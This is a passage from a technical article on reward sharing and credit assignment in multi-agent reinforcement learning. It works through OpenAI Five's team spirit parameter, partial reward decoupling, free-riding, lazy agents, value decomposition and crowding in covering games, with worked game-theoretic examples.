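Unlike traffic lights, robots can move, and moving changes which successes fall inside a robot's radius. The noise calculation leaves this out because it treats k as fixed. If a robot moves from a quiet corridor to a busy loading bay, its reward goes up at once, while G stays the same or falls because the corridor is now unwatched. The reward is highly sensitive to this move but badly aligned with G, so the robot learns the wrong behaviour from a clear signal. In one of Agogino and Tumer's rover simulations,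 agents with a highly sensitive individual reward did worse the longer they trained. Fixing the groups before the episode starts would remove the gain from moving, but the designer would have to know in advance which robots will depend on each other.

### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

The best width may also change during training. Early on, an agent has to learn skills that mostly affect its own results, and for these a clear signal matters more than the interests of the team. OpenAI used this idea in OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. Five copies of one neural network controlled the team's five heroes.

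Each hero first earns a raw reward ρᵢ, for example for collecting gold or staying healthy. As Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a parameter τ, which they call team spirit, then mixes this with the team's mean raw reward ρ̄:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

At τ = 0 each hero keeps its own raw reward, and at τ = 1 all five receive the mean of their raw rewards. Some events, such as destroying an enemy tower, add to the raw reward of every hero, so the heroes share some interests even at τ = 0.

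The noise calculation from the traffic lights gives the number of tries a hero needs at each value of τ, relative to τ = 0. A hero's own raw reward enters rᵢ with weight 1 − 0.8τ, and each teammate's enters with weight τ/5. If the raw rewards are independent and equally variable, the relative number of tries is 1 + 0.16τ²/(1 − 0.8τ)². We can measure alignment by how much a hero's teammates must gain, in total, before the hero can raise rᵢ by giving up 1 of its own raw reward. That threshold is 1 + 5(1 − τ)/τ.

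| τ | Tries needed, relative to τ = 0 | Gain to teammates that outweighs a loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no gain is enough |
| 0.3 | 1.02 | more than 12.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | more than 6 |
| 0.8 | 1.79 | more than 2.25 |
| 1 | 5 | more than 1 |

Going from 0 to 0.5 adds about a tenth to the number of tries, whereas going from 0.8 to 1 almost triples it. In a real game the raw rewards are not independent, because heroes fight side by side, so these numbers show only the general pattern of the trade-off.

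Berner and colleagues also say they start low because less sharing reduces the variance of the gradient while the heroes are still learning to fight. They compared several values of τ in early training, using a skill rating on which random play scores 0 and the version that beat the champions scores 254. Below a rating of about 125, heroes with τ = 0 learned fastest. Values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and 0.5 was fastest at ratings of 150 and 175.

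The comparison stops there, well short of expert play. Berner and colleagues hypothesised that τ = 1 would be best later in training, because it optimises what the designers care about. Their full training runs don't settle the question either. In the main run, they raised τ from 0.3 to 1.0 but also changed many other settings. A second run, Rerun, started from scratch and raised τ from 0.3 to 0.8. They planned to continue to 1.0, but Rerun matched the main run's skill first. Full sharing was evidently not needed to reach that level, though it might have helped beyond it.

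Team spirit sets how much of their rewards the heroes share, regardless of where they are. A hero gains as much from a distant teammate's success as from a nearby teammate's, so the rule itself gave the heroes no reason to stay close, although at one stage all five began moving along a single lane.

### Choosing teammates by influence

Proximity credit uses distance as a stand-in for influence. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* uses partial reward decoupling, which tries to estimate influence directly. The method looks for each agent's relevant set, which is the agents whose expected future rewards depend on what that agent does now. The agent's update then includes only the rewards of its relevant set.

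The method finds the relevant set by training a neural network to predict each agent's future rewards from the whole team's states and actions. The network's attention mechanism gives every teammate a weight that controls how much that teammate's action can affect the prediction. If robot B gets a weight near zero when the network predicts robot A's rewards, B's action has almost no effect on the prediction, so the method leaves A's rewards out when it updates B. One version applies a cut-off to the weights. A "soft" version multiplies each teammate's reward by its weight, much like the traffic rule that uses α^d, except that the weights are learned instead of taken from a map.

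If the relevant sets are correct, this avoids the trade-off. The rewards of agents outside the set contribute nothing to the update on average, so dropping them removes noise without changing the direction of learning. But the sets are estimated, and a small attention weight is evidence, not proof, that one agent doesn't affect another. If the network fails to detect a rare but important influence, the agent will lose a reward it needed to learn from.

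One test shows how this differs from a payment radius. Twenty-four agents, in three teams of eight, move around the same square area, each heading for its own goal. An agent loses reward only if it collides with a teammate. A payment radius would group agents from different teams whenever they crossed paths. After training, the agents' attention weights, averaged over 5,000 episodes, were substantial only for teammates and near zero for the other sixteen agents. By the calculation for independent rewards, going from 24 agents to 8 should reduce the number of tries to a third.

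The researchers compared the method with several others, including the same learning algorithm without decoupling, on seven tasks: collision avoidance, a pursuit game, a pressure-plate puzzle, level-based foraging and three StarCraft battles. The soft version came first on every task except the pressure-plate puzzle, where QMix beat it. To check whether noise explained the improvement, they took policies from several points in training and computed 100 independent gradient estimates for each, with and without decoupling. The ordinary algorithm's gradient variance had large spikes, which decoupling mostly avoided. This supports the noise explanation, although the spikes might not account for the whole improvement.

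Decoupling helps little when nearly every agent affects every other, as at a crowded junction where each car's move constrains the others. The relevant set then includes most of the team, so there is little to drop.

### Shared and individual rewards as a drone team grows

If the noise argument is right, sharing with the whole team will cause more trouble as the team gets larger. Li and Li (2026), in *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks*, report a comparison of this kind. Their simulated drones leave a base to do tasks scattered over a grid, such as inspecting wind turbines. Each task takes one to five time steps, and there are as many drones as tasks. A mission succeeds if the drones finish every task and all have enough battery left to get home.

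The shared mode uses a team reward. In the individual mode, the drones act one after another, and the simulator rewards each for the progress its own action made. When the last task is finished, each drone also receives a bonus for its remaining battery charge, or a penalty if it has too little to return. The individual mode therefore still includes a reward that depends on the whole team's success.

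On a 5 × 5 grid with between two and ten drones, individual and shared rewards led to similar success rates, though drones with individual rewards finished in fewer steps. Li and Li then enlarged the grid to 6 × 6, 7 × 7 and 8 × 8, with 15, 20 and 26 drones, keeping tasks at about 40 per cent of locations. Success stayed close to 100 per cent with individual rewards but fell sharply with shared rewards, under which the drones failed to learn a workable policy on the larger grids. Li and Li attribute this to credit assignment, because each drone's reward depends less on its own actions as the team grows.

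The drop is in the predicted direction, but its size is harder to explain by noise alone. Going from 10 to 26 drones should multiply the number of tries needed by 2.6, which would slow training without making the task unlearnable, though slow learning can look like failure in a run of fixed length. The experiment also enlarged the grid along with the team, and larger grids mean longer flights and more locations to learn about. On the 5 × 5 grid, where only the number of drones and tasks changed, success in the shared mode rose as the team grew, because the drones came across tasks more often. The shared reward also comes from an earlier design with its own formula, so the two modes may differ in more than how widely they share.

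The task also suits individual rewards. One drone can inspect a turbine alone, and each step of its work counts equally towards its own reward and the mission, so individual rewards lose little alignment. They would lose more if every inspection needed two drones at once, as with the beam that takes two robots to lift.

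## Free-riding: being paid for the work of others

A clear learning signal doesn't guarantee that an agent will work, because what the agent learns from it may be that effort doesn't pay. Free-riding is withholding effort because the reward from others' effort arrives anyway. It depends on three premises:

- effort costs the agent something;
- the agent receives the reward, or much of it, without making the effort;
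- the agent can tell, either from what it observes or from its experience in training.

Software doesn't get tired, so a designer can make the first premise false by leaving penalties out of the reward. In practice, designers often penalise robots for battery use, movement or collisions, because real robots have to limit all three. Even without an explicit penalty, an agent loses out whenever helping with one task keeps it from earning a reward elsewhere.

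### What an effort returns to the agent that makes it

Suppose four robots are inside the payment radius, and one of them can make an extra effort that takes 5 from its own reward and adds 8 to the value of the success. The effort is worth making, since 8 is more than 5. But under an equal split the robot gets back only 8/4 = 2, a net loss of 3, so it learns to withhold the effort.

If all four robots face this choice and all work, they add 32, and each receives 8, less 5 for working, which leaves 3. A robot that stops while the other three work receives 6 with nothing subtracted. If nobody works, each gets 0. A robot gains 3 by stopping whatever the others do, so this is a four-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

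Under full payment, the robot gets back 8, so it makes the effort and gains 3. With a bonus of kV, it gets back 32 and would put in as much as 31 worth of effort to add 8, which is the opposite mistake of making too much effort.

In general, let Δ be the reward the effort adds and c its cost. With k agents inside the radius, an equal split makes the effort worthwhile for the agent making it only if Δ/k > c. In this example, the condition fails with just two robots, because each would get back 4 for an effort that costs 5. A robot that is only passing through the radius reduces the return as much as a teammate does.

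Full payment gives agents inside the radius the right incentive if the designer's goal is the value of the success, counted once, minus every agent's costs. An agent's effort then changes its own reward and the team's net result by the same amount, Δ − c. If the designer cares only about the success and charges for effort only as a training device, full payment still loses some useful work, because agents skip any effort that adds less than it costs.

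Effort usually comes in degrees. Suppose an amount of effort x costs c per unit and adds ωx^β to the team's result, with β between 0 and 1, so that each further unit adds less than the one before. An agent that receives 1/n of the result increases its effort until the next unit costs as much as the agent's share of what that unit adds:

ωβx^(β−1)/n = c, so x = (ωβ/(nc))^(1/(1−β))

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a collection of test environments for agents whose interests partly conflict, gives this formula for the equilibrium in which all the agents contribute equally. With β = 0.5 and four agents, each makes a sixteenth of the effort it would make if it received all the value it added, and it adds a quarter as much value. The shortfall is an instance of a more general theorem about teams that the economist Bengt Holmström proved in 1982. *Coopetition-Gym v1* can add a loyalty term to the rewards,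 which raises effort above this level.

### When one worker is enough

When every nearby agent receives the full reward, an agent has a reason to work only if its work changes the outcome. In the warehouse, two robots are enough to hold the runaway cart. If holding it drains the battery and the reward includes a penalty for that, a third robot scores higher by parking beside the cart, where it still receives 1. This doesn't hurt the team, and it saves some battery.

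The difficulty is settling which agents do the work. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives a small example. Two agents each choose to work or idle. Both receive a reward of 1 if at least one of them works, and working subtracts 0.4 from an agent's own reward. An agent that works therefore gets 0.6 whatever its partner does, while an agent that idles gets 1 if its partner works and 0 if its partner idles. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one agent works and the other free-rides. In the third, each agent works with probability 0.6, so the probability that both idle and the job fails is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

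The same calculation applies to k agents inside a payment radius. Let p be the probability that each one works. An agent is indifferent between working and idling when the chance that all the others idle, (1 − p)^(k−1), equals the cost, 0.4.

| Agents inside the radius | Chance that each works | Chance that nobody works |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.36 |

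At this equilibrium, a wider radius makes failure more likely, even though every agent would receive the full value of a success. Training might instead settle on an equilibrium with one dedicated worker, which is better for the team. With two agents, their rewards total 1.6 if one works, compared with 1.2 if both do.

Qu and colleagues observed this kind of arrangement in a simplified version of Overcooked, a cooking game. Two agents on a 5 × 5 grid carry onions to a pot. Both receive a reward of 1 whenever either picks up an onion and 10 whenever either delivers one, but each loses 0.2 for every move it makes and 2 for a collision. The agents learned with independent PPO, a common policy-gradient method in which each agent trains on its own reward. In all 30 training runs, one agent came to avoid moving and collected the reward from its partner's deliveries.

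An idle agent would gain by working if its trips added deliveries, since even a round trip of ten moves incurs a penalty of only 2 and brings both agents 11. The final rewards alone therefore don't explain this result. The idleness more likely starts early in training, when moving lowers an agent's reward. A beginner wanders, losing 0.2 with each step, sometimes bumps into its partner and rarely delivers anything. If the partner becomes competent first, the slower learner can raise its reward at once by standing still. Qu and colleagues also found that teams received more reward when both agents contributed, so the idle agents had not settled into an efficient division of labour.

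When Qu and colleagues paired agents from different training runs, pairs of free-riders did badly because each agent had learned to rely on a partner to do the work. A designer who tests agents only with the partners they trained with could miss this problem.

To counter free-riding, Qu and colleagues changed the training and left the rewards alone. Each agent practises with an adversary in its partner's place. The adversary tries to lower the agent's reward but is penalised for departing from the real partner's behaviour. The simplest way to hurt a free-rider is to stop working, so an agent trained this way learns to do some of the work itself. A parameter τ sets how far the adversary may depart from the partner's behaviour. For games with two agents and a finite number of actions, Qu and colleagues prove that the two agents' effort costs differ by at most δ in every equilibrium once τ exceeds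 a constant divided by δ². Halving δ therefore quadruples this threshold.

In Overcooked, free-riding disappeared as τ rose, and the team's reward increased. In Tag, a game in which two chasers pursue a runner, the method slightly lowered the reward during training but performed much better with unfamiliar partners. Training with a partner that may stop working lowers the reward when the real partner is reliable.

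### Waiting for someone else to search

An agent can't join in what others have found while it is searching. Ecologists study this kind of free-riding with the producer–scrounger model, which Vickery and colleagues published in 1991. In a group of foraging animals, producers search for food, and scroungers watch the producers and join them when they find some. *Consequences of multiple simultaneous opportunities to exploit others’ efforts on free riding* (Dubois and Richard‐Dionne, 2020) sets out the payoffs, which apply equally well to a team of n robots in which a share q search and the rest wait.

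Each find is worth F. The finder keeps a for itself before anyone else arrives, then splits the remaining F − a equally with all the joiners. There are (1 − q)n joiners, so each equal portion is

x = (F − a) / (1 + n − qn)

Over a period in which each searcher makes one find, a searcher receives a + x. A joiner takes part in all qn finds and receives qnx. Waiting and searching pay the same when

a + x = qnx, or a = (qn − 1)x

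Substituting for x and multiplying out gives

a(1 + n − qn) = (qn − 1)(F − a)

The terms in aqn cancel, which leaves an = qnF − F, so

q = a/F + 1/n

If fewer robots than this search, searching pays more than waiting and draws some of them back. If more search, waiting pays more.

In a team of ten with no finder's advantage (a = 0), one robot searches and nine wait. If the finder keeps 30 per cent, four search. In that second case, if F = 10, each portion x is 1, so a searcher receives 3 + 1 = 4 and a joiner receives 1 from each of four finds, also 4. If all ten searched, each would receive 10. Because robots can wait, each receives 60 per cent less than it could have, or 90 per cent less when a = 0.

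Equal payoffs are only an approximate test of equilibrium in a small team, because a robot that switches changes everyone's payoff. With four searchers, a joiner that starts searching leaves five others waiting and receives 3 + 7/6, or about 4.17, which is more than the 4 it would get by continuing to wait. A fifth robot will therefore start searching, and after that no robot gains by switching alone. With a = 0, the same check gives two searchers instead of one.

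Proximity credit with an equal split corresponds to a = 0, provided that robots can get inside the radius before the success, for example when a survivor has to be dug out after one robot has found where to dig. Full payment would not help, because a joiner would receive F for each of the qn finds and a searcher only for its own, so the two would again earn the same with a single searcher. Full payment solved the earlier problem because the robots were inside the radius whether or not they made the effort, but here the choice between searching and waiting determines which payments a robot collects. With an unlimited radius, searchers would also receive F for every find, and waiting would gain them nothing.

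A larger reward wouldn't help either, since q depends on the fraction a/F and not on the size of F. To get all ten robots to search, a designer would have to let the finder keep 90 per cent of the reward. That could defeat the purpose of sharing if digging out a survivor takes several robots, because the helpers would get very little.

The derivation assumes that:

- the team exploits one find at a time;
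- joiners notice every find and reach it in time, at no cost;
- a robot cannot search and wait for others' finds at once;
- all searchers are equally good at searching;
- the number of things left to find doesn't run down.

Dubois and Richard‐Dionne relax the assumption that there is only one find at a time. If an average of m finds are available at once, the joiners spread out over them, and the share of robots that search, q, becomes a/F + m/n. If each searcher has a probability f of finding something at any moment, then m = qnf, and solving for q gives (a/F)/(1 − f). With a finder's share of 30 per cent, 40 per cent of the robots search when f = 0.25 and 60 per cent when f = 0.5. The incentive to wait is therefore strongest when finds are rare, as survivors in a collapsed building would be.

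They confirmed the direction of these effects in a simulation whose foragers followed simple rules instead of using game theory. Each forager kept the tactic that had just fed it. An unsuccessful scrounger went back to searching, and a searcher switched to scrounging after several failures in a row. Animal experiments also support the role of the finder's share. More animals search when food is scattered over many small patches, where the finder can eat most of a patch before others arrive.

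Making a task easier can make free-riding worse. *Enhanced Food Availability can Deteriorate Fitness through Excessive Scrounging* (2023) adds easy food to the model, which both producers and scroungers can find, while only producers can reach the rest. It shows that more food can leave the foragers with less to eat, because more of them scrounge. The paper also applies the idea to workers in a company.

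### Lazy agents

An agent can stop contributing even when it has nothing to gain by idling. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call this the lazy agent problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. They first observed it with a centralised learner, a single program that receives two agents' observations and chooses both agents' actions. After one agent had learned something useful, the other got in its way when trying new actions. This lowered the team's reward, so training discouraged the second agent from trying anything.

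Their example is a football team of two, with goals as the team reward. Suppose the better player scores with 30 per cent of its shots and the weaker one with 10 per cent. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of passing, the team loses 0.2 goals on average, so training makes it shoot less. This is the right choice in the short term, but if the weaker player stops shooting, it can't improve, and the team ends up with one scorer when it could have had two.

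The weaker player is not free-riding, because it saves nothing by passing, and if it could shoot well, shooting would raise its own reward. More generally, agents have no reason to free-ride under a pure team reward if effort carries no penalty. Each agent's reward is the team's result, G, so an agent that withholds useful effort lowers its own reward by exactly as much as it lowers G. At worst, an agent is indifferent because its effort would not change G.

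Agents may still idle under such a reward. The effect of their own actions may be too small to detect among those of a large team, they may have stopped exploring as the weaker footballer did, or they may be unnecessary. The soundest test is to replace the idle agent with a competent, active one and measure the change in G and in the agent's own reward, including any penalty for effort. If both rise, the idle agent was lazy in Sunehag and colleagues' sense, or had failed to learn for some other reason. If G rises but the agent's own reward falls, it was free-riding. If G stays the same, the agent was unnecessary.

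Researchers don't always distinguish between these. Qu and colleagues describe some of their chasers in Tag as free-riding, although both chasers receive the same reward for each catch and there is no penalty for moving. A chaser that leaves the work to its partner in that game is more like the weaker footballer. Rewarding it for effort might get it moving, but its inaction comes from how it learned rather than from its incentives.

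### Value decomposition

Sunehag and colleagues' answer to laziness keeps the team reward and changes how agents learn from it. As in Wolfpack, the agents use Q-learning, which estimates the return to expect from each action. A centralised learner estimates one value for the whole team's joint action. Value decomposition assumes that this value is roughly a sum with one term per agent:

Q(h₁, …, hₙ, a₁, …, aₙ) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

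Here hᵢ is the history of what agent i has observed and done, and aᵢ is its next action. Training compares the sum with the team reward that follows and corrects all the terms by the same error. But each term can learn only what its own agent's history helps to predict. If agent 1 delivers an item out of agent 2's sight, nothing in agent 2's history signals the coming reward, so over many deliveries agent 1's term learns to predict it and agent 2's does not. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own term. Together these choices maximise the sum, so the agents can act separately.

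Sunehag and colleagues tested the method on seven two-agent tasks in which each agent could see only a 5 × 5 patch of a grid. In Fetch, the team scores 3 when an agent picks up an item and 5 when it brings the item back. In Switch, the agents have to pass each other on the way to opposite ends of a map, which may have only a narrow corridor. In Checkers, one agent gains 10 for an apple and loses 10 for a lemon, while the other gains or loses 1, so the second should clear away the lemons and leave the apples to the first. The researchers trained each method ten times per task, for 50,000 episodes each time. Every version with value decomposition did much better than independent agents learning straight from the team reward, and better than the ordinary centralised learner.

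In recordings from Fetch, the terms separated as intended. An agent's own term rose sharply just before the agent delivered an item, even though the environment rewarded the whole team without indicating who had earned the reward.

In Fetch with a single corridor, where the two agents get in each other's way, agents with value decomposition but separate networks still suffered from laziness. Agents that shared one network, with an extra input identifying each agent, learned the task perfectly. When two agents share a network, the weaker one can use whatever the better one learns, so it can't fall behind as easily. But sharing caused problems in Checkers, where the same apple was worth ten times as much to one agent as to the other.

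The sum is also an approximation. Suppose two robots earn 1 if both lift a beam and 0 otherwise. If training covers all four combinations equally often, the best-fitting sum gives 0.75 when both lift, 0.25 when one does and −0.25 when neither does. Each robot would still choose to lift, but all four values are wrong. Later methods such as QMIX and QPLEX combine the terms in more flexible ways.

More flexible sums have not made value decomposition the best choice for larger teams. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared eleven methods on tasks with a shared reward. In a level-based foraging task with two agents, the average return was 0.98 for QPLEX, 0.89 for QMIX and 0.81 for MAA2C. MAA2C is an actor-critic method, which trains policies using an estimate of the team's return and doesn't divide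 that estimate among the agents. With seven agents on a larger grid, the average return was 0.71 for MAA2C, 0.06 for QMIX and 0.00 for QPLEX. The larger task differed in more than the number of agents, but Papadopoulos and colleagues also saw value decomposition fall behind as teams grew in two other kinds of task.

Undivided team rewards can evidently work. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) cite earlier results in which agents trained on the team reward alone matched those trained with methods built for credit assignment. They also train a team of language models on one collective reward.

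### Contribution-gated credit

Where agents do have a reason to free-ride, a designer can try to make payment depend on taking part. The drones in *Less is More* train with such a rule, called contribution-gated credit assignment. Four pursuers chase an evader, and they succeed when any of them comes within 8 metres of it. At that moment, the rule gives each pursuer a raw score. The score is zero beyond the 60-metre limit. Otherwise it is

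αₚ · e^(−d/d₀) + αᵥ · (closing speed, if positive) + αᵣ (if d is at most 8 metres)

where d is the pursuer's distance from the evader, the closing speed is the rate at which that distance is shrinking, and d₀ and the three α's are constants. A pursuer's share of the capture reward is its raw score divided by the sum of all the scores. The rule then multiplies every share by a participation ratio. A pursuer counts as participating if it is within 60 metres and its closing speed is above 0.5 metres per second, and the ratio is

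ρ = min(1, number participating ÷ half the number of surviving pursuers)

For illustration, let αₚ and αᵣ be 1, αᵥ be 0.1 and d₀ be 30 metres. Pursuer A makes the capture from 8 metres away while closing at 5 metres per second. B is 30 metres away and closing at the same speed. C hovers 20 metres away, and D guards an exit 70 metres away. The last column gives the shares if B hovers too.

| Pursuer | Share if A and B are closing in | Share if only A is closing in |
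|---|---|---|
| A, makes the capture | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| B, 30 metres away | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| C, hovering at 20 metres | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| D, guarding at 70 metres | 0 | 0 |

B loses three-quarters of its share by stopping, so the rule gives it a strong reason to keep going. But C receives 14 per cent for hovering, because the distance term rewards it for being near even though it doesn't count as participating. The participation ratio doesn't correct this, since two participants out of four are enough for the full reward. When the ratio does fall, it penalises everyone, so A's share drops by more than a third when B stops.

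The drones caught the evader in 75.3 per cent of episodes with contribution gating and in 56.9 per cent without it, averaged over three training runs with 500 test episodes each. Success rates varied between runs by about 9 percentage points in both cases, so the difference is about two and a half standard errors. This is encouraging, but with only three runs on each side, the difference could still be due to chance.

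*Less is More* did not measure free-riding directly, since it neither counted the drones that hung back nor compared how much each one contributed. Collisions fell from 38.9 to 22.3 per cent when the drones trained with the gate, a drop nearly as large as the rise in success. Fewer crashes could therefore account for much of the improvement even if the drones shirked as often as before. The drones' rewards also include a separate penalty for laziness, which the paper doesn't define. The method gates both the credit for a capture and the reward for approaching the evader, which applies in full within 40 metres and fades to nothing at 80, so the comparison can't show which part of the method helped.

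There may have been little free-riding to prevent. The drones receive no information about their teammates, so during a chase none of them can tell whether the others will succeed without its help. They also share a single policy, so an update that teaches one drone to hang back teaches the others to do the same in that situation, which would lower the reward for all of them. But they could still learn separate roles, because each drone's input includes its own identity.

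A drone can still pass the gate and earn credit without helping. It can rush towards the evader late and at low speed, since counting as participating requires a closing speed of only 0.5 metres per second and the drones' top forward speed is 8. Closing speed also depends on the evader's movement. If two pursuers drive the evader towards a drone that is hovering idly, the distance between the idle drone and the evader shrinks, and the idle drone counts as participating. The pursuers behind the evader may get no credit for speed. The evader can fly at 9 metres per second, so a drone chasing it in a straight line at top speed falls behind by a metre every second, even as it forces the evader into a teammate's path.

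## Crowding: too many agents at one success

Crowding occurs when more agents gather at one place or task than it can use, while other places or tasks go unserved. It can happen even under a rule that rewards only the agents that take part. In the warehouse, two robots are enough to hold the cart, but the third helper grips it just as firmly, so it would pass any test of participation. If another cart is rolling loose in the next hall, the third helper should be there instead.

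Unlike a free-rider, a crowding agent may work hard where its work adds nothing, so punishing idleness doesn't prevent crowding. A designer can test for crowding by moving one agent from the busy place to the best unserved one. If the team's result improves, the busy place was crowded. Free-riding can also lead to crowding, as when robots that waited for others to search all converge on the first find.

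### Two sites and two agents

Suppose site A is worth 10 and site B is worth 4. Each needs one agent, and the team has two. The sites are far enough apart that no agent is inside the payment radius of both. The team does best with one agent at each site, for a total of 14.

| Where the agents go | Team's result | Rewards under full payment | Rewards under an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at A | 10 | 10 and 10 | 5 and 5 |
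| One at each site | 14 | 10 and 4 | 10 and 4 |
| Both at B | 4 | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 |

Starting from the best arrangement, the agent at B can move to A and raise its reward from 4 to 10 under full payment, or from 4 to 5 under an equal split. Under either rule, both agents end up at A, the team loses 4, and neither agent gains by moving to B.

If B is worth 6, the agent at B would drop from 6 to 5 by moving under an equal split, so it stays and the team collects 16. Under full payment it still gains by moving, from 6 to 10. With two agents, an equal split causes crowding when B is worth less than half as much as A, and full payment causes it when B is worth any less than A. Full payment did better on effort, because it gave agents near a success a good reason to work, while an equal split gave them too little. A designer who switches from an equal split to full payment to reduce free-riding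 may get crowding instead.

A bonus of kV is even worse. Two agents at A receive 20 each. If B is worth 6, two agents at B receive 12 each, and either would receive only 10 by moving to A alone. The team could therefore settle with both agents at B, for a total value of 6 out of a possible 16.

Shrinking the radius until only the agent that touches the target is rewarded doesn't remove the incentive to crowd. If both agents race to A and each wins half the time, each has an expected reward of 5, the same as under an equal split. An unlimited radius does remove the incentive. Under full payment, each agent then receives the team's total reward, so an agent at a crowded A raises its own reward from 10 to 14 by leaving for B. The drawback is that a team reward gives a noisier learning signal.

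Even when spreading out is an equilibrium, the agents still have to settle who goes where. Suppose B is worth 6 and the rule is an equal split. If the agents share one policy and have no information that tells them apart, their choices can differ only by chance. If each goes to A with probability p, an agent can expect 10 − 5p from going to A and 3 + 3p from going to B. These are equal at p = 7/8. Both agents then go to A about 77 per cent of the time, and the team averages 11.25 instead of the 16 it would get if they spread out. An input identifying each agent would let a shared policy send them to different sites.

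Agents that improve their rewards one at a time eventually settle in games of this kind, but they may make the team worse off in the process. *Covering Games* (Gairing, 2010) uses a quantity called the potential, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. For an equal split, the potential is the sum over all sites of V(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k), where V is the site's worth and k is the number of agents there. Whenever one agent moves and gains some amount, the potential rises by exactly that amount. With A worth 10 and B worth 4, the potential is 14 when the two agents are apart and 15 when both are at A. The agent that moves from B to A gains 1 and raises the potential by 1, while the team's result falls by 4.

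### What each rule guarantees

With more agents and sites, the loss depends on the sites' values and on which agents can reach them. A designer often has to choose the reward rule before knowing either. Marden and Wierman (2013), in *Distributed Welfare Games*, treat this choice as assigning each agent a reward function so that the resulting game has good properties, such as a guaranteed limit on how bad an equilibrium can be.

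Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, calculate this guarantee exactly for covering games. In their version, each agent chooses one site from those it can reach. A site yields its full value if at least one agent chooses it, and extra agents add nothing. Each agent at a site receives a fraction f(k) of the site's value, where k is the number of agents there. Full payment is f(k) = 1 and an equal split is f(k) = 1/k. The team's result at the worst equilibrium, divided by the best possible result, is called the price of anarchy. For any f that doesn't increase with k, in games where up to n agents can choose the same site, its lowest possible value is

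1/(1 + χ), where χ is the largest of j·f(j) − f(j + 1), for j from 1 to n − 1, and (n − 1)·f(n)

For full payment, χ = n − 1 and the guarantee is 1/n. For an equal split, χ = (n − 1)/n and the guarantee is n/(2n − 1), which is always more than half. The last column of the table gives the best guarantee any f can achieve.

| Agents | Full payment | Equal split | Best possible f |
|---|---|---|---|
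| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Simple examples reach these limits. Suppose ten agents choose among ten sites, one worth 1.01 and the others worth 1. Under full payment, all ten go to the first site, and the team collects 1.01 out of a possible 10.01. For an equal split, suppose instead that one site is worth 10 and the other nine are worth slightly less than 1. If all ten agents are at the large site, each receives 1, which is more than it would get at any other site, so none gains by moving. The team collects 10 out of almost 19.

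In both examples the crowded arrangement is the only equilibrium, so a better learning algorithm would not help the team avoid it. Ramaswamy and colleagues also calculate the guarantee for the best equilibrium of each game, known as the price of stability. Under full payment and under an equal split, this guarantee is no higher than the guarantee for the worst equilibrium.

These are worst cases over every possible set of sites. If there are as many sites as agents, all the sites are worth the same, and every agent can reach every site, an equal split leads to one agent at each site.

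### Why an equal split keeps at least half

The guarantee of one half goes back to a more general theorem that Adrian Vetta published in 2002. As Liu, Chong and Pezeshki (2016), in *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups*, restate it, the theorem has these conditions:

- each agent's reward is at least what the team would lose if that agent dropped out;
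- the agents' rewards add up to no more than the team's result;
- an extra agent never lowers the team's result, and it adds less when more agents are already active (a property called submodularity).

Let E be the team's result at an equilibrium and O the best possible result. Each agent could move from its current site to its place in the best arrangement. By the first condition, its reward there would be at least what its presence added to the team's result. At an equilibrium no agent gains by moving, so its current reward is at least that large. By submodularity, these additions total at least O − E across all agents, so their current rewards do too. Those rewards can't total more than E, so E ≥ O − E, which means E is at least half of O. The proof also works for equilibria in which agents choose at random.

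An equal split satisfies all the conditions in a covering game. An agent alone at a site receives the site's whole value, which is what the team would lose without it. An agent that shares a site receives part of the value, even though the team would lose nothing without it. Giving each agent the full value breaks the second condition, since two agents at site A receive a total of 20 for a success worth 10. The excess grows with each additional agent at the site.

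The guarantee is stronger when agents rarely duplicate each other's work. Liu and colleagues give it as 1/(1 + c), where c is the largest fraction of an agent's contribution that the other agents can cancel. In a covering game c can be 1, because a second agent at a site adds nothing. If the others could never cancel more than 30 per cent of any agent's contribution, every equilibrium would achieve at least 77 per cent of the best result.

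### Paying less at crowded sites

A designer can improve on an equal split by giving out less than the full value at a crowded site. Gairing derived the rule that gives the best guarantee. In the version for up to ten agents, a lone agent receives the full value, two receive 0.418 of it each, three receive 0.254 each, and ten receive 0.065 each. Two agents at a site receive about 84 per cent of its value between them, and ten receive 65 per cent, which makes empty sites relatively more attractive. Suppose site A is worth 10 and site B is worth 4.5. Under an equal split, both agents go to A, because each gets 5 there. Under Gairing's rule, an agent that joins another at A gets only 4.18, so one agent goes to each site.

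For large teams, the rule guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best result. Assuming the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP, no efficient centralised algorithm can guarantee more for covering problems. Agents with well-chosen local rewards can therefore match the best worst-case guarantee available to a central planner with limited time.

However, improving the worst equilibrium can make the best one worse. When B is worth 4, the only equilibrium under Gairing's rule still has both agents at A. Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that this tradeoff is unavoidable when payments depend only on a site's value and the number of agents there. A rule that guarantees more than half of the best arrangement's value at every equilibrium cannot also guarantee that the best arrangement is an equilibrium. A rule that pays a lone agent in full and pays nothing at a shared site does guarantee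 this, but its worst equilibrium can be only half as good.

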